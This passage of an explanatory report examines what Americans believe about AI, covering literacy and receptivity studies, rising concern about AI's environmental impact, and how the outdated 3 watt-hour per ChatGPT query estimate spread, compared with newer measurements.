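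Science fiction explains these mistakes less well. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports what 5,119 adults wrote when asked for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, and only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Another 7% mentioned images and videos, 6% generative AI or language models, and 3% search engines. Films like these feature machines with minds and plans of their own, while the most popular wrong answers in the quiz were that a chatbot looks up stored answers or follows a script.

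The first thing that comes to mind may not be what shaped a person's beliefs, however. Pew asked for a "type" of AI, which invites people to name a product. Someone could answer "ChatGPT" and still fear future AI because of *The Terminator*. Pew had never asked the question before, so the answers can't show whether people who now think of chatbots first used to think of robots.

Chat interfaces encourage people to picture AI as more human, because chatbots write in the first person and many can talk. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports that 65% of LLM users had held spoken, back-and-forth conversations with one. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked about 12,000 Americans on an online panel to complete the sentence "AI is like...", in monthly rounds between May 2023 and August 2024. The answers included a tool, a library, a friend and a thief.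 Over that period, the metaphors became 34% more human-like on the researchers' measure. Possible causes include voice features, friendlier chatbots, news coverage and the spread of chatbots to new users.

The language companies use can also change what people believe, as Chen and colleagues showed in an earlier experiment with 470 people and the same videos. People who watched the companion video rated LLMs higher than everyone else on 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things (2.76 against 2.40 on a seven-point scale). The effect was small, and even these viewers gave LLMs low ratings for emotions. Advertising that calls a product a companion could have a similar effect, and people see far more of it than one short video. The term "hallucination" also comes from human psychology, and the 21% who thought it meant images in the AI's mind took it literally.

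### Do people who understand AI like it more?

Seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) mostly found that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it. The researchers also asked four groups, including business students and LinkedIn users, what they expected, and between 64% and 74% of each group predicted the opposite. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

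"AI literacy" here means objective knowledge of AI, and "receptivity" means a person's inclination to use it. One study compared 27 countries and found that those with more AI talent had less receptive populations, even after accounting for income, education and life expectancy. However, it measured literacy by things like job titles and programming activity, which are weak evidence of what ordinary people know. The other six studies gave individuals a multiple-choice test of 17 or 25 questions. The last column shows how much receptivity changed with each additional correct answer.

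| Respondents | Measure of receptivity | Scale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for four writing assignments | 1–5 | −0.05 |
| 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tools in the past six months | 1–5 | −0.09 |
| 1,006 adults matched to the US population | Preference for AI over a human in five tasks | 1–7 | −0.10 |
| 1,000 online panel members | Agreement with four statements about AI products | 1–7 | −0.04 |
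| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human in 26 tasks | 1–7 | −0.05 |
| 1,006 consumer panel members, split into two groups | Preference for AI in tasks that seem to need human qualities | 1–7 | −0.12 |
| | Preference for AI in tasks that do not | 1–7 | +0.08 |

In the study matched to the US population, people who answered ten more of the 25 questions correctly scored about one point lower on preference for AI. In the consumer panel study, people who knew more were less willing to let AI write an opinion piece but more willing to let it check facts.

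Tully and colleagues argue that people who don't understand how software could write a poem or tell a joke are more likely to find it magical, and that the resulting awe makes them want to use it. People with lower scores did agree more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems magical." But in the study matched to the US population, this feeling accounted for only 0.01 to 0.03 of the total link of 0.10, so most of the link must have other causes.

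Wanting to use AI is also different from having a favorable attitude toward it. The study of 1,000 panel members came closest to measuring attitudes, because one of its statements was that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. It found the weakest link between knowing less about AI and being receptive to it. Participants who knew less were also more afraid of AI's effect on humanity and thought it less capable. In a follow-up to the study of 26 tasks, people who knew less also considered AI less ethical. People with low AI literacy thus tended to be both more willing to use AI and more afraid of it.

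Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, narrowed the finding further by reanalyzing the data on past use, separating writing assistants such as ChatGPT from image generators, productivity tools, website builders and health apps. From very low to very high literacy, the estimated chance of never having used a given tool rose from 50% to 82% for the other kinds of tool, but only from 27% to 35% for writing assistants, an increase that could be due to chance. With the original study's statistical controls, the link for writing assistants became significant but remained weaker. The reanalysis covers only one of the seven studies, and the undergraduates who knew less had also been more willing to use a chatbot.

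Careless respondents could account for some of this pattern, because a person who clicks at random fails the literacy test and also reports using tools that most people have never tried. But they are unlikely to account for all of it. Tully and colleagues used attention checks, and the link with past use remained when they controlled for scores on a general knowledge test, which careless people would also fail.

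Other findings are also mixed. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) found that people with a better understanding of AI ethics considered some uses of AI less acceptable, but the AI experts in Pew's 2024 survey were much more positive than the public, though they had chosen to work in the field. These comparisons cannot show that knowledge changes attitudes, because none of the researchers changed what people knew. Tully and colleagues measured literacy but did not try to raise it, which they considered difficult to do in a short time.

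Chen and colleagues did try to change what people knew, if only slightly, in an experiment with 470 people. Those who watched the machine video rated their overall feelings about LLMs at 4.98 out of 7, compared with 4.48 among those who watched nothing, which is the opposite of what the magic theory would predict. But the difference was only half a point, on a single question that people answered soon after the video. Since the comparison group watched no video, people may have been responding to a pleasant, professional video about AI rather than to the explanation in it.

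## What Americans believe about AI and the environment

In the main surveys on AI and the environment, pollsters asked people how worried they were, but not the factual question of how much electricity and water AI uses.

### The rise in concern, 2025 to 2026

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which the Associated Press runs with the research organization NORC, surveys Americans on energy and climate together with the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC). In September 2025, AP-NORC (2025) asked 3,154 adults how concerned they were about the environmental impacts of four industries, one of which was AI. It also asked whether AI would do more to help or to hurt the environment over the next ten years. The two organizations returned to both subjects with 3,424 adults in July 2026. Labow (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental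 consequences of AI*, reports these changes, in percent:

| | September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, all adults | 41 | 53 |
| Extremely or very concerned, ages 18 to 29 | 38 | 60 |
| AI will do more to hurt than help the environment | 33 | 47 |

The published margins of error are 2.4 points for 2025 and 2.2 for 2026, so the margin for a change between the two surveys is about 3.3 points. The rises of 12 and 14 points among all adults are far larger. If about a fifth of each sample was under 30, the margin for the change in that group is roughly 7 points, well below the 22-point rise.

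One of these questions measures an attitude and the other a prediction, so neither measures a misconception. In 2025, 25% of Americans thought AI would not make much difference to the environment, 24% were not sure, and 18% thought it would do more to help than hurt.

Both surveys mixed randomly recruited and opt-in respondents. EPIC (2025) explains that part of the 2025 sample came from NORC's randomly recruited panel and part from Dynata, an opt-in supplier, with quotas for age, race and ethnicity, gender, and education. NORC then adjusted the combined data to reduce bias from the opt-in part. The margins of error depend on how well that adjustment worked, especially for young adults, where Pew found so many bogus respondents in opt-in polls. But careless answers would have affected both years, so they are unlikely to explain a 22-point change.

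Park reports a sharp rise from Pew's October 2026 survey, which used only randomly selected respondents, and this supports the same conclusion. Pew's percentages are not comparable with AP-NORC's because Pew asked about the next 20 years rather than the next ten and offered different answers. But both found a large rise that was strongest among young people.

Young adults account for only part of the rise in concern in the AP-NORC surveys. Concern among them rose by 22 points, but this added only between four and five points to the national figure, so concern must also have risen by nine or ten points among people aged 30 and over.

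### Explanations for the rise

Americans did not become more worried about the environment in general. EPIC's *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate* (2026) reports that AI was the only one of the four industries for which concern rose significantly. People would pay an average of about $29 a month to combat climate change, the lowest inflation-adjusted amount in the ten years the question has been asked. Views on whether climate change is happening and whether humans cause it were stable. Something about AI or the news on it must therefore explain most of the change.

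The construction of data centers is an obvious possible explanation. By July 2026, many more Americans had seen one being built or read about a local dispute, and 57% were highly concerned about data centers' effect on local water supplies. But people had also become more negative about AI for other reasons. Someone who has come to dislike AI because of its effect on jobs or schools may answer any question about it more negatively, including one on the environment. The surveys cannot separate the effect of this growing dislike of AI from the effect of new information about the environment.

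Party explains part of the pattern. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports that Democrats were 13 points more likely than Republicans to be highly concerned in 2025, the smallest partisan gap for any of the four industries. A year later the gap had roughly doubled. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned, up from about half, compared with half of independents and four in ten Republicans. Republican concern had therefore changed little. Democrats' distrust of the Trump administration may have contributed too, since its plan for AI included cutting back environmental rules to speed up construction. Democrats were also more worried about the environment to begin with, and so more likely to react to news about AI's electricity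 use.

In 2025, 45% of college graduates were highly concerned about AI's environmental impact, compared with 25% of people who had not finished high school, so a lack of education does not explain the concern. College graduates may have read more about the subject, though what they read was not necessarily accurate.

### Why people worry more about AI than about meat or flying

In 2025, more people were highly concerned about AI than about cryptocurrency, meat production or air travel. The table shows the answers, in percent, next to rough estimates of yearly global greenhouse gas emissions. The estimates come from the International Energy Agency for data centers and air travel, the University of Cambridge for Bitcoin, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization for livestock.

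| Industry | Extremely or very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Not very or not at all concerned | Emissions, in million tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 41 | 30 | 27 | 180 (all data centers) |
| Cryptocurrency | 29 | 27 | 43 | 40 (Bitcoin only) |
| Meat production | 29 | 36 | 34 | 6,000 (all livestock, including dairy) |
| Air travel | 23 | 41 | 34 | 950 |

Livestock produce more than thirty times the emissions of all data centers, and air travel produces about five times as much as data centers. The figures are not strictly comparable, but the differences are too large for that to matter. The livestock estimate converts methane and other gases into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, while the one for air travel leaves out the warming effect of vapor trails. The figure for data centers covers every online service, and AI accounted for only part of it.

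The survey doesn't show that Americans are misinformed, because AP-NORC did not ask anyone to rank the industries or say which one pollutes most. People rated each industry separately, so a person could be very concerned about all four. The industries also differ less when the count includes people who were only somewhat concerned. About seven in ten people were at least somewhat concerned about AI, and nearly two-thirds about meat and air travel. AI stood out mainly in the share of people who were extremely concerned, which was 24%, compared with 11% for meat and 8% for air travel.

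People can also reasonably worry more about an industry that is growing fast than about a larger one that is not. Data centers used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Ramakrishnan and Sanders cite a forecast from the same laboratory that the share could reach 11.8% by 2030. Growth that fast would require new power plants, many of which would burn gas. Public concern may also make more difference for AI than for established industries such as cattle and airlines, because the country can still decide how many data centers to build and what will power them.

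But growth alone cannot justify the ranking if the concern is about the climate. In the fastest-growth scenario of the International Energy Agency's 2025 report on AI, data centers emit around 500 million tons a year by 2035. That is about half of what air travel emits now and less than a tenth of what livestock emit. Someone who worries much more about AI than about meat, and only because of climate change, has probably misjudged their relative emissions or expects far faster growth than in the agency's scenario.

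But the question was about "environmental impacts", which also include water use, air pollution, noise and the loss of farmland, and some of these are mainly local. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that the water data centers use for cooling is "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive". National totals are of little use in judging whether someone who lives near a planned data center is right to worry about it.

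People may also worry less about an industry's environmental harm if they think its product is worth having. Most Americans eat meat and many fly, so to be very concerned about either is to criticize their own habits. Those who see little benefit in AI have no such reason to excuse its emissions. In the 2025 survey, twice as many people thought AI would hurt society as thought it would help (44% against 22%). This would explain why AI came first even if no one had a false belief about how much it pollutes.

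### What quantities people have in mind

Interviews with some of the respondents suggest why they hold these views. A 26-year-old New Yorker told McDermott and Sanders, who covered the 2025 survey for the Associated Press, that AI used an "absurd amount" of energy. A 29-year-old in Ohio worried that fossil fuels would supply much of the growing demand. In 2026, a computer science student told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that data centers were taking water from farmers. None of these remarks contains a number, so we can't tell whether the speakers had a realistic amount in mind.

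News coverage doesn't necessarily help people form an accurate idea of how much energy data centers use. Ramakrishnan and Sanders mention a United Nations University report that compared the environmental footprint of data centers with those of some of the world's largest countries. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centers used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Both descriptions can be correct, since 1.5% of the world's electricity is more than the United Kingdom uses, but they leave very different impressions.

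Few studies have asked people for estimates. *From Perception to Action* (Patkar, Rani and colleagues, 2026) did so in an online survey of 77 people in March and April 2025. The researchers, who work at universities in Switzerland and Germany, report that 88% of respondents misestimated chatbots' energy use, although 52% had called themselves well aware of it and another 43% somewhat aware. The survey cannot establish that this misconception is widespread.

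The researchers recruited people through academic and professional mailing lists, LinkedIn and emails to known chatbot users. A third of the respondents worked in research or education, and 31% were developers or engineers. The sample did not represent the public of any country, and people with less technical knowledge might have given quite different answers.

The scoring is a bigger problem. In one question, respondents estimated how much energy a ChatGPT query takes compared with a Google search. The most common answer was five times as much (37 people), followed by ten times (25) and twice (6). Patkar and colleagues put the true figures at 0.3 to 0.4 watt-hours for a query and 0.04 for a search, so a query uses about 8 to 10 times as much energy. They do not explain how they arrived at 88%, or 68 people, but exactly 68 people answered twice, five times or ten times. If those are the people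 they counted, they marked "ten times" as wrong even though it matches their benchmark. The benchmark is also open to dispute, because Google's own 2009 figure for a search was 0.3 watt-hours, which would make a query and a search about equal.

The other estimation question asked how many ChatGPT prompts use as much energy as fully charging an iPhone 14. The researchers calculated the answer as 30 to 40, but the choices were 20, 50, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, so nobody could answer correctly. Nearly half of the respondents picked 20 or 50, the two closest. The other 53% chose 100 or more, which means they thought a prompt used less energy than it does.

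Judged by the researchers' own benchmarks, most of the errors were underestimates. The study provides no evidence that people exaggerate the energy use of chatbots, but it is too small and unusual to show that people in general underestimate it. Patkar and colleagues acknowledge that their questions measured perceived awareness rather than factual knowledge.

### A survey question that contained the claim

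Much earlier, in May 2023, the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 adults whether they knew that an average conversation with ChatGPT takes about 16 ounces of water (*Most Americans don't realize ChatGPT conversations use water*, 2023). Only 10% said yes, 66% said no, and 25% chose "What's ChatGPT?" Verasight recruited its panel partly at random and partly through online targeting.

Few Americans had heard the water claim six months after ChatGPT's release. Even the 10% may be too high, because some people say yes to almost any survey question and others may only have heard that AI uses water in some way. Pew measured a rise in concern about AI between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. If hardly anyone knew of the water claim in May 2023, it cannot have contributed much to that rise.

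However, the question cannot show what people believed about water. Verasight presented the figure from researchers' rough estimate as established fact and gave people no way to reject it. Someone who thought the figure was far too high would have had to answer no, just like someone who had never thought about the subject.

Asking the question this way also introduced about 900 respondents to the claim that a chat uses a pint of water, and they had little reason to doubt it coming from a polling company. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people are more likely to believe a statement if they have seen it before. A thousand people are too few to affect national opinion, but the headline spread the claim further by reporting that people did not know it. A better question would ask how much water, if any, people think a conversation uses, and let them answer that they do not know.

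### Awareness of one's own use

Research from Britain and Australia suggests that many people ignore the environmental footprint of their own chatbot use or have never thought about it. The Engineer's *UK public oblivious to AI energy use* describes a survey conducted for the Institution of Engineering and Technology in late 2024, which found that only 16% of the British public was aware of the environmental impacts of large language models. The article also repeats an estimate that a query uses 10 to 30 times the energy of a web search, which may have misinformed its readers.

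The ADM+S Centre's *Australians aware of AI’s environmental costs* (2026) describes online focus groups in which people generally knew from news reports or social media that AI uses a lot of electricity and water. Few had connected this with their own use, and many had never considered the physical equipment that runs a chatbot. One participant had always thought of AI as "a tiny thing in your phone".

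The same research found that people were more likely to remember vivid comparisons, such as the claims that a single prompt kills a tree or that generating one sentence is like pouring away five liters of water. Five liters is about ten times the amount Verasight's question gave for a whole conversation. So someone who rarely thinks about the footprint of using a chatbot can still remember a wildly exaggerated figure for it. Focus groups cannot show how common this is, in Australia or elsewhere.

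People who are concerned are not always willing to give something up, either. In the survey by Patkar and colleagues, 69% of respondents liked the idea of an energy-efficient chatbot mode, but only 39% would choose a more efficient model if it performed worse.

The rise in concern is well measured, but the evidence that people are wrong about how much energy and water AI uses is weak. A survey could test this by asking a random sample of Americans what percentage of the country's electricity data centers use. An open-ended question would work better than a list of choices, because people who are guessing tend to pick something near the middle of a list. It would also help to ask about a few other industries, because people often overestimate small percentages of any kind. A high average guess for data centers would be evidence of a misconception about AI only if people overestimated the other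 industries less.

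## The claim that a chatbot query uses ten times the energy of a web search

A common claim is that one ChatGPT query uses about 3 watt-hours of electricity, ten times as much as a Google search. The 3 watt-hour figure is about ten times too high for an ordinary text query today. It is unclear whether the tenfold ratio is right, because the figure for a search dates from 2009.

### Where the two figures came from

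The "ten times" figure began as a remark about money. In February 2023, John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard keyword search. Inquirer's *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem* (2023), a reprint of the Reuters story, discusses what search companies would have to pay, much of it for chips. Hennessy expected the cost to fall quickly and called it "a couple year problem at worst."

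A ratio of costs is poor evidence about energy use. The same story gives a Morgan Stanley estimate that a Google search cost roughly a fifth of a cent. If a search used 0.3 watt-hours and electricity cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost 0.003 cents, or 1.5% of the total. A chatbot reply that cost ten times as much as a search could therefore use twice as much electricity or thirty times as much.

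The remark became an energy figure in October 2023, when de Vries (2023), a PhD candidate in Amsterdam, multiplied Google's 0.3 watt-hours per search by ten in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*. De Vries checked the result against an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers to answer 195 million requests a day. If every server drew its full 6.5 kilowatts around the clock, they would use 564,000 kilowatt-hours a day, or 2.9 watt-hours per request. De Vries gave this as the upper limit based on those numbers.

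The check had a serious weakness. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) points out that SemiAnalysis had assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 tokens of output (about 1,500 words) per query. The average reply in a large collection of chatbot conversations was under 300 tokens. De Vries also cited a measurement of 3.96 watt-hours per request for BLOOM, an open language model, but it came from a research system that handled 558 requests an hour and processed each one separately. Commercial chatbots save a lot of energy by processing many requests at once. Two of the three figures were therefore too high, for separate reasons, and the other came from a remark about money, so they only seemed to confirm one another.

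The figure for a search is weak too. Google (2009) published it to rebut an exaggerated claim that a search took half the energy of boiling a kettle. It put a search at 0.3 watt-hours, including work done in advance such as building the search index. Servers have become far more efficient since then, and Vanderbauwhede, in *Emissions from ChatGPT are much higher than from conventional search*, adjusted for better hardware and cooling to get about 0.04 watt-hours. But a search also does more than it did in 2009, and many results pages now include an AI summary, so the true figure could be higher or lower than Google's.

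Recent estimates for an ordinary chatbot query mostly fall between 0.24 and 0.34 watt-hours. Depending on the figure used for a web search, a query takes between slightly less energy than a search and more than eight times as much. The "ten times" claim could be nearly right, even though it is based on a wrong estimate of 3 watt-hours per query.

### How the claim spread

The claim reached a wide audience through the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the electricity industry. Its report *Powering Intelligence* (2024) listed among its key messages that a ChatGPT request uses 2.9 watt-hours and a Google search 0.3, or "10x the electricity". EPRI called the numbers estimates but did not mention that 2.9 was a maximum.

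Within weeks, Axios' *AI data center demand poised to juice U.S. power needs* (2024) presented it as a "stunning stat", and The Star's *Power grab* (2024) credited it to Goldman Sachs as well as EPRI. The Star's *Generative AI's environmental impact in figures* (2025) stated as fact that every request uses 2.9 watt-hours and named the International Energy Agency as the source of the comparison. A month later, Trindade Pereira (2025) repeated the comparison for Euronews. A reader of several of these articles might have thought that a bank, a research institute and an international agency had each measured the same thing. The identical figure of 2.9 suggests that all three relied on one calculation.

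*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) measured how common the claim had become. Luccioni and colleagues searched Google News for "ChatGPT energy consumption" and read 100 articles published by April 11, 2025. Of these, 53% gave the 3 watt-hour figure or the ten-times ratio, and another 22% gave other precise figures for ChatGPT queries. The paper reports that none of the articles in these two groups mentioned uncertainty or cited sources. Only 5% of the 100 articles called for caution or said the true figures were unknown.

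The finding about missing sources is probably too harsh. One of Luccioni and colleagues' examples, the Euronews article, names EPRI, though not the original calculation. The search term selected articles about ChatGPT's energy use, so the 53% does not apply to news about AI in general. The analysis also does not measure how many Americans read or believed these articles.

The timing of the claim also does not fit the main changes in public opinion. Pew had already measured the jump in concern about AI by early August 2023, two months before de Vries published the 3 watt-hour estimate. Concern about AI's environmental impact then rose sharply between September 2025 and July 2026, after several much lower estimates had come out. The old figure may have kept circulating and contributed to that rise, but no survey has tested this.

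### Newer estimates for an ordinary query

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, published its estimate for GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in February 2025. Parameters are the numbers that make up a model, and producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for each parameter used. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4o used 100 billion parameters for each token and that a typical reply was 500 tokens long, which comes to 100 trillion operations per reply.

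Nvidia's H100 chip can do 989 trillion operations a second, so at full speed the reply would take a tenth of a second. Chips that run chatbots probably reach about a tenth of that speed, so the reply would take about one second. A chip can draw up to 1,500 watts, including its share of the power used by the server and the building, and Epoch AI assumed that it draws 70% of that on average. One second at 1,050 watts uses about 0.3 watt-hours.

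OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size or how busy its chips were, so the estimate was very uncertain. Epoch AI says other assumptions could lower it to 0.1 watt-hours or raise it to between 1 and 4. Its estimate was lower than de Vries's mainly because it assumed a shorter reply, but also because it assumed a newer chip and a model that used fewer parameters. The drop from 3 to 0.3 watt-hours is therefore partly a correction and partly real progress since early 2023.

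In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on his personal blog that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed the number but noted that Altman did not explain how OpenAI had calculated it, what counted as a query, or whether the figure included cooling and idle machines.

That August, Google published a much fuller account, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Google measured the power use of the machines that run its chatbot, Gemini, and found that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, the processors and memory around them 0.06, idle machines kept ready for busy periods 0.02, and cooling and other overhead 0.02. The total leaves out training, the internet connection and the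 user's own device. When Google counted only the AI chips, and only in its most efficient data centers, the result was 0.10 watt-hours, so the choice of what to count can more than double an estimate.

Google also reports that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which it attributes mostly to improvements in its models. If that is right, the median was about 8 watt-hours in May 2024, when EPRI published its figure of 2.9 watt-hours for ChatGPT. The old claim, which was about ChatGPT, may therefore have been too low for Gemini at the time.

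Researchers at Microsoft reached a similar result by calculation. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) estimated a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query for large models running on H100 chips, with half of all queries between 0.16 and 0.60. In the version published in *Joule* in 2026, they concluded that prominent public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high.

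The newest comparison, *TokWatt* (Bahi, October 2026), reached much the same figure. It adjusted 134 published estimates from 13 sources so that they all counted the chips, the rest of the server, and the building's overhead. A short chat answer took 0.34 watt-hours, with a range of 0.16 to 0.99. The five estimates for the standard version of a major chatbot, or for a similar large system, were all between 0.24 and 0.42.

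Google and Microsoft have an interest in low estimates, but Epoch AI arrived at 0.3 watt-hours before either company published anything. The agreement among the five estimates is still weaker evidence than five separate measurements would be, because only Google measured a working chatbot. Three of the others are calculations that rest on assumptions about models and hardware, and Altman did not explain his figure.

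Adding the energy used to develop the model raises the total. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide that Epoch AI updated in July 2026, estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the development energy. That is still only a fifth of the old figure.

### Reasoning, video and agents

All these figures are for short text answers, and other uses of AI can take hundreds of times as much energy. Bahi's central estimates are 1.2 watt-hours for an image, 4.7 for an answer from a reasoning model, 124 for a short video and 150 for a task given to a coding agent.

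Reasoning models produce intermediate working, which takes energy even if the user never sees it. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested models that can work with or without this step, in 44 setups, and reports that turning it on raised energy use about 3.7 times. Energy use also depends heavily on the model and hardware. Among models that scored above 80% on a difficult mathematics competition, the chips used from 1.5 to 50 watt-hours per correct answer.

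An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, for example by reading files, running programs and correcting its own mistakes. One instruction can lead to dozens of calls to the model, and at each call the model processes a growing record of the work so far. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that an agent working step by step used 63 times as much energy per token of output as a fully loaded chat system. Part of that gap probably comes from the test itself, because the chat system was handling many requests at once. A company could narrow the gap by running many agents on the same machines.

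Long inputs also increase a query's energy use. Epoch AI estimated that attaching a 10,000-token document, about the length of a long magazine article, would raise the energy used by a GPT-4o query from 0.3 to 2.5 watt-hours. Attaching 100,000 tokens, or roughly 200 pages, would raise it to almost 40 watt-hours.

There is much less evidence on the energy use of these heavier uses than on that of chat. Bahi's figure for an agent task comes from a single analysis of one person's records. For a session of coding with an agent, two analysts estimated 41 and 600 watt-hours from their own records. Estimates for a short video range from 4.3 to 944 watt-hours, all for open models. No company has published measurements for its own leading video or agent systems.

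The median doesn't show how much energy these heavy uses take. It is the middle value when queries are ranked by energy use, so it would stay the same even if the largest queries took a thousand times more energy. Bahi gives an example of a day with 20 short answers, three reasoning answers, one long document, two images and one agent task. The median of those 27 requests is 0.34 watt-hours, but the average is 6.5, and the agent task accounts for 85% of the day's total.

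Google's median hides even more of the variation between prompts, because it is one model's average. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each of the models behind Gemini, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that handled the middle prompt, 0.24 watt-hours. They chose a median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, so an average would not represent typical use. A median is suitable for estimating the energy of a typical question, but calculating total energy requires multiplying the average by the number of queries. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion queries a day would take 0.7 million kilowatt-hours, or 0.7 watt-hours each, more than twice their median. If a tenth of the queries were long ones, the average would be 1.7 watt-hours.

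### A year of queries in an American household

A person who sends 30 chatbot queries a day sends 10,950 a year. At the newer estimate of 0.3 watt-hours per query, they use 3.3 kilowatt-hours a year, or 0.03% of the 10,500 kilowatt-hours that Epoch AI gives for the average American household. That electricity would cost about 55 cents at 16.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the older estimate of 3 watt-hours per query, they use 33 kilowatt-hours, or 0.3% of the household's electricity, which would cost about $5.50.

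The table extends the calculation to other uses, with Bahi's estimates for everything except the first two rows.

| Daily use | Watt-hours each | Kilowatt-hours per year | Share of household electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ordinary queries, newer estimate | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.03% |
| 30 ordinary queries, old estimate | 3 | 33 | 0.3% |
| 30 reasoning answers | 4.7 | 51 | 0.5% |
| 1 short video | 124 | 45 | 0.4% |
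| 1 agent task | 150 | 55 | 0.5% |
| 10 agent tasks | 150 | 548 | 5.2% |

Only the use in the last row would noticeably raise an electricity bill if the computing took place at home. Most people do not use AI this way, though some programmers do.

The table also shows that a tenfold difference would matter little to a household, even if the figure were exactly right, because a search uses so little energy. In its 2009 post, Google compared the energy for a search to what a human body burns in ten seconds, so ten times as much is what it burns in 100 seconds. Hardly anyone worried about the electricity their own searches used, and at the old figures, a person who replaced 30 searches a day with 30 chatbot queries would add less than 0.3% to their household's electricity use.

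The ratio matters more to a company that answers billions of queries. Trindade Pereira calculated that with 9 billion searches a day, the difference would add up to nearly 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about as much as 950,000 American households use. That total depends on the outdated figure of 2.9 watt-hours, but even small amounts per query can add up at that scale. It can therefore be reasonable to worry about the total electricity demand of data centers, even though one person's few chatbot questions make little difference to it.

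### Missing context or missing data

People who have looked into the claim disagree about why it misled so many others. Andy Masley, whose essay on the subject Epoch AI recommends, blames numbers given without context. Few people know how many watt-hours they use in a day, so 3 watt-hours could seem like a lot. Gilbert (2025), in *Is ChatGPT bad for the environment?*, makes the same argument using an electric oven as a comparison. The oven uses about 4 kilowatt-hours in an hour, enough for 1,379 messages even at EPRI's estimate of 2.9 watt-hours per ChatGPT message.

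The household calculation supports this explanation. Chatbot use accounts for a very small share of a household's electricity at 3 watt-hours per query and an even smaller share at 0.3, so readers could not have judged from the correct figure alone whether to worry. News stories did compare ChatGPT's energy use to that of a Google search, and Luccioni and colleagues found others that compared it to that of American households or LED bulbs. The problem was which comparison the writers chose. Companies also choose their comparisons, as Google did when it compared the energy use of its median prompt to less than nine seconds of television.

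The number was wrong, which lack of context also doesn't explain. Luccioni and colleagues blame the companies for leaving outsiders to guess. They examined 754 notable AI models from 2010 to early 2025. Developers gave direct figures on energy or emissions for 10% of the models from 2022. That share fell after ChatGPT's release, and by early 2025 developers released too little about most new models for anyone to make an estimate. In May 2025, models with this little disclosure handled 84% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models.

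The timing also supports this explanation. De Vries suggested in 2023 that regulators require companies to disclose their energy use, but neither OpenAI nor Google gave a figure per query until mid-2025. Once they did, others began to use their numbers. Ritchie notes in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that the International Energy Agency, which news stories had named as a source for the 2.9 watt-hours, quotes the Google and OpenAI figures in its latest report.

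In February 2025, a LinkedIn post stated that using GPT-4 ten times a day for a year emitted as much carbon dioxide as a flight from New York to Paris. Science Feedback's *Training and using ChatGPT uses a lot of energy* traced this to EcoLogits, an online calculator that relied on a guess at GPT-4's size because OpenAI had not published it. The calculator's figure for writing a single tweet was about 55 watt-hours, more than 150 times Altman's later figure for an average query. GPT-4 was an older and probably less efficient model, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The post described its calculations as "imperfect", but that caveat is easily lost when people share the comparison.

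However, secrecy doesn't excuse everyone who repeated the claim. De Vries gave 2.9 watt-hours as a maximum, but EPRI and the journalists who followed it left out that it was a maximum. The age of the search figure was also public. Epoch AI produced a much better estimate without data from OpenAI, so others could have questioned the old one sooner.

Some critics add that the figures companies eventually released were selective, which is partly true. OpenAI gave a number without explaining how it was calculated. Google published its figure after it had fallen 33-fold, reported a median, and covered only text queries. Outside estimates suggest both numbers are about right for ordinary questions, so the problem is what they leave out. Epoch AI, Gilbert and Ritchie, who all stress how little energy a query takes, also want companies to disclose more.

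Secrecy and careless copying explain why an outdated estimate of 3 watt-hours lasted so long, while lack of context explains why someone might conclude from it that chatting with an AI is a large part of their energy use. Better disclosure would now matter most for agents, because anyone who applies the figure of 0.3 watt-hours to an agent task could underestimate its energy use by a factor of several hundred.

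## Two widely repeated claims about AI's use of water

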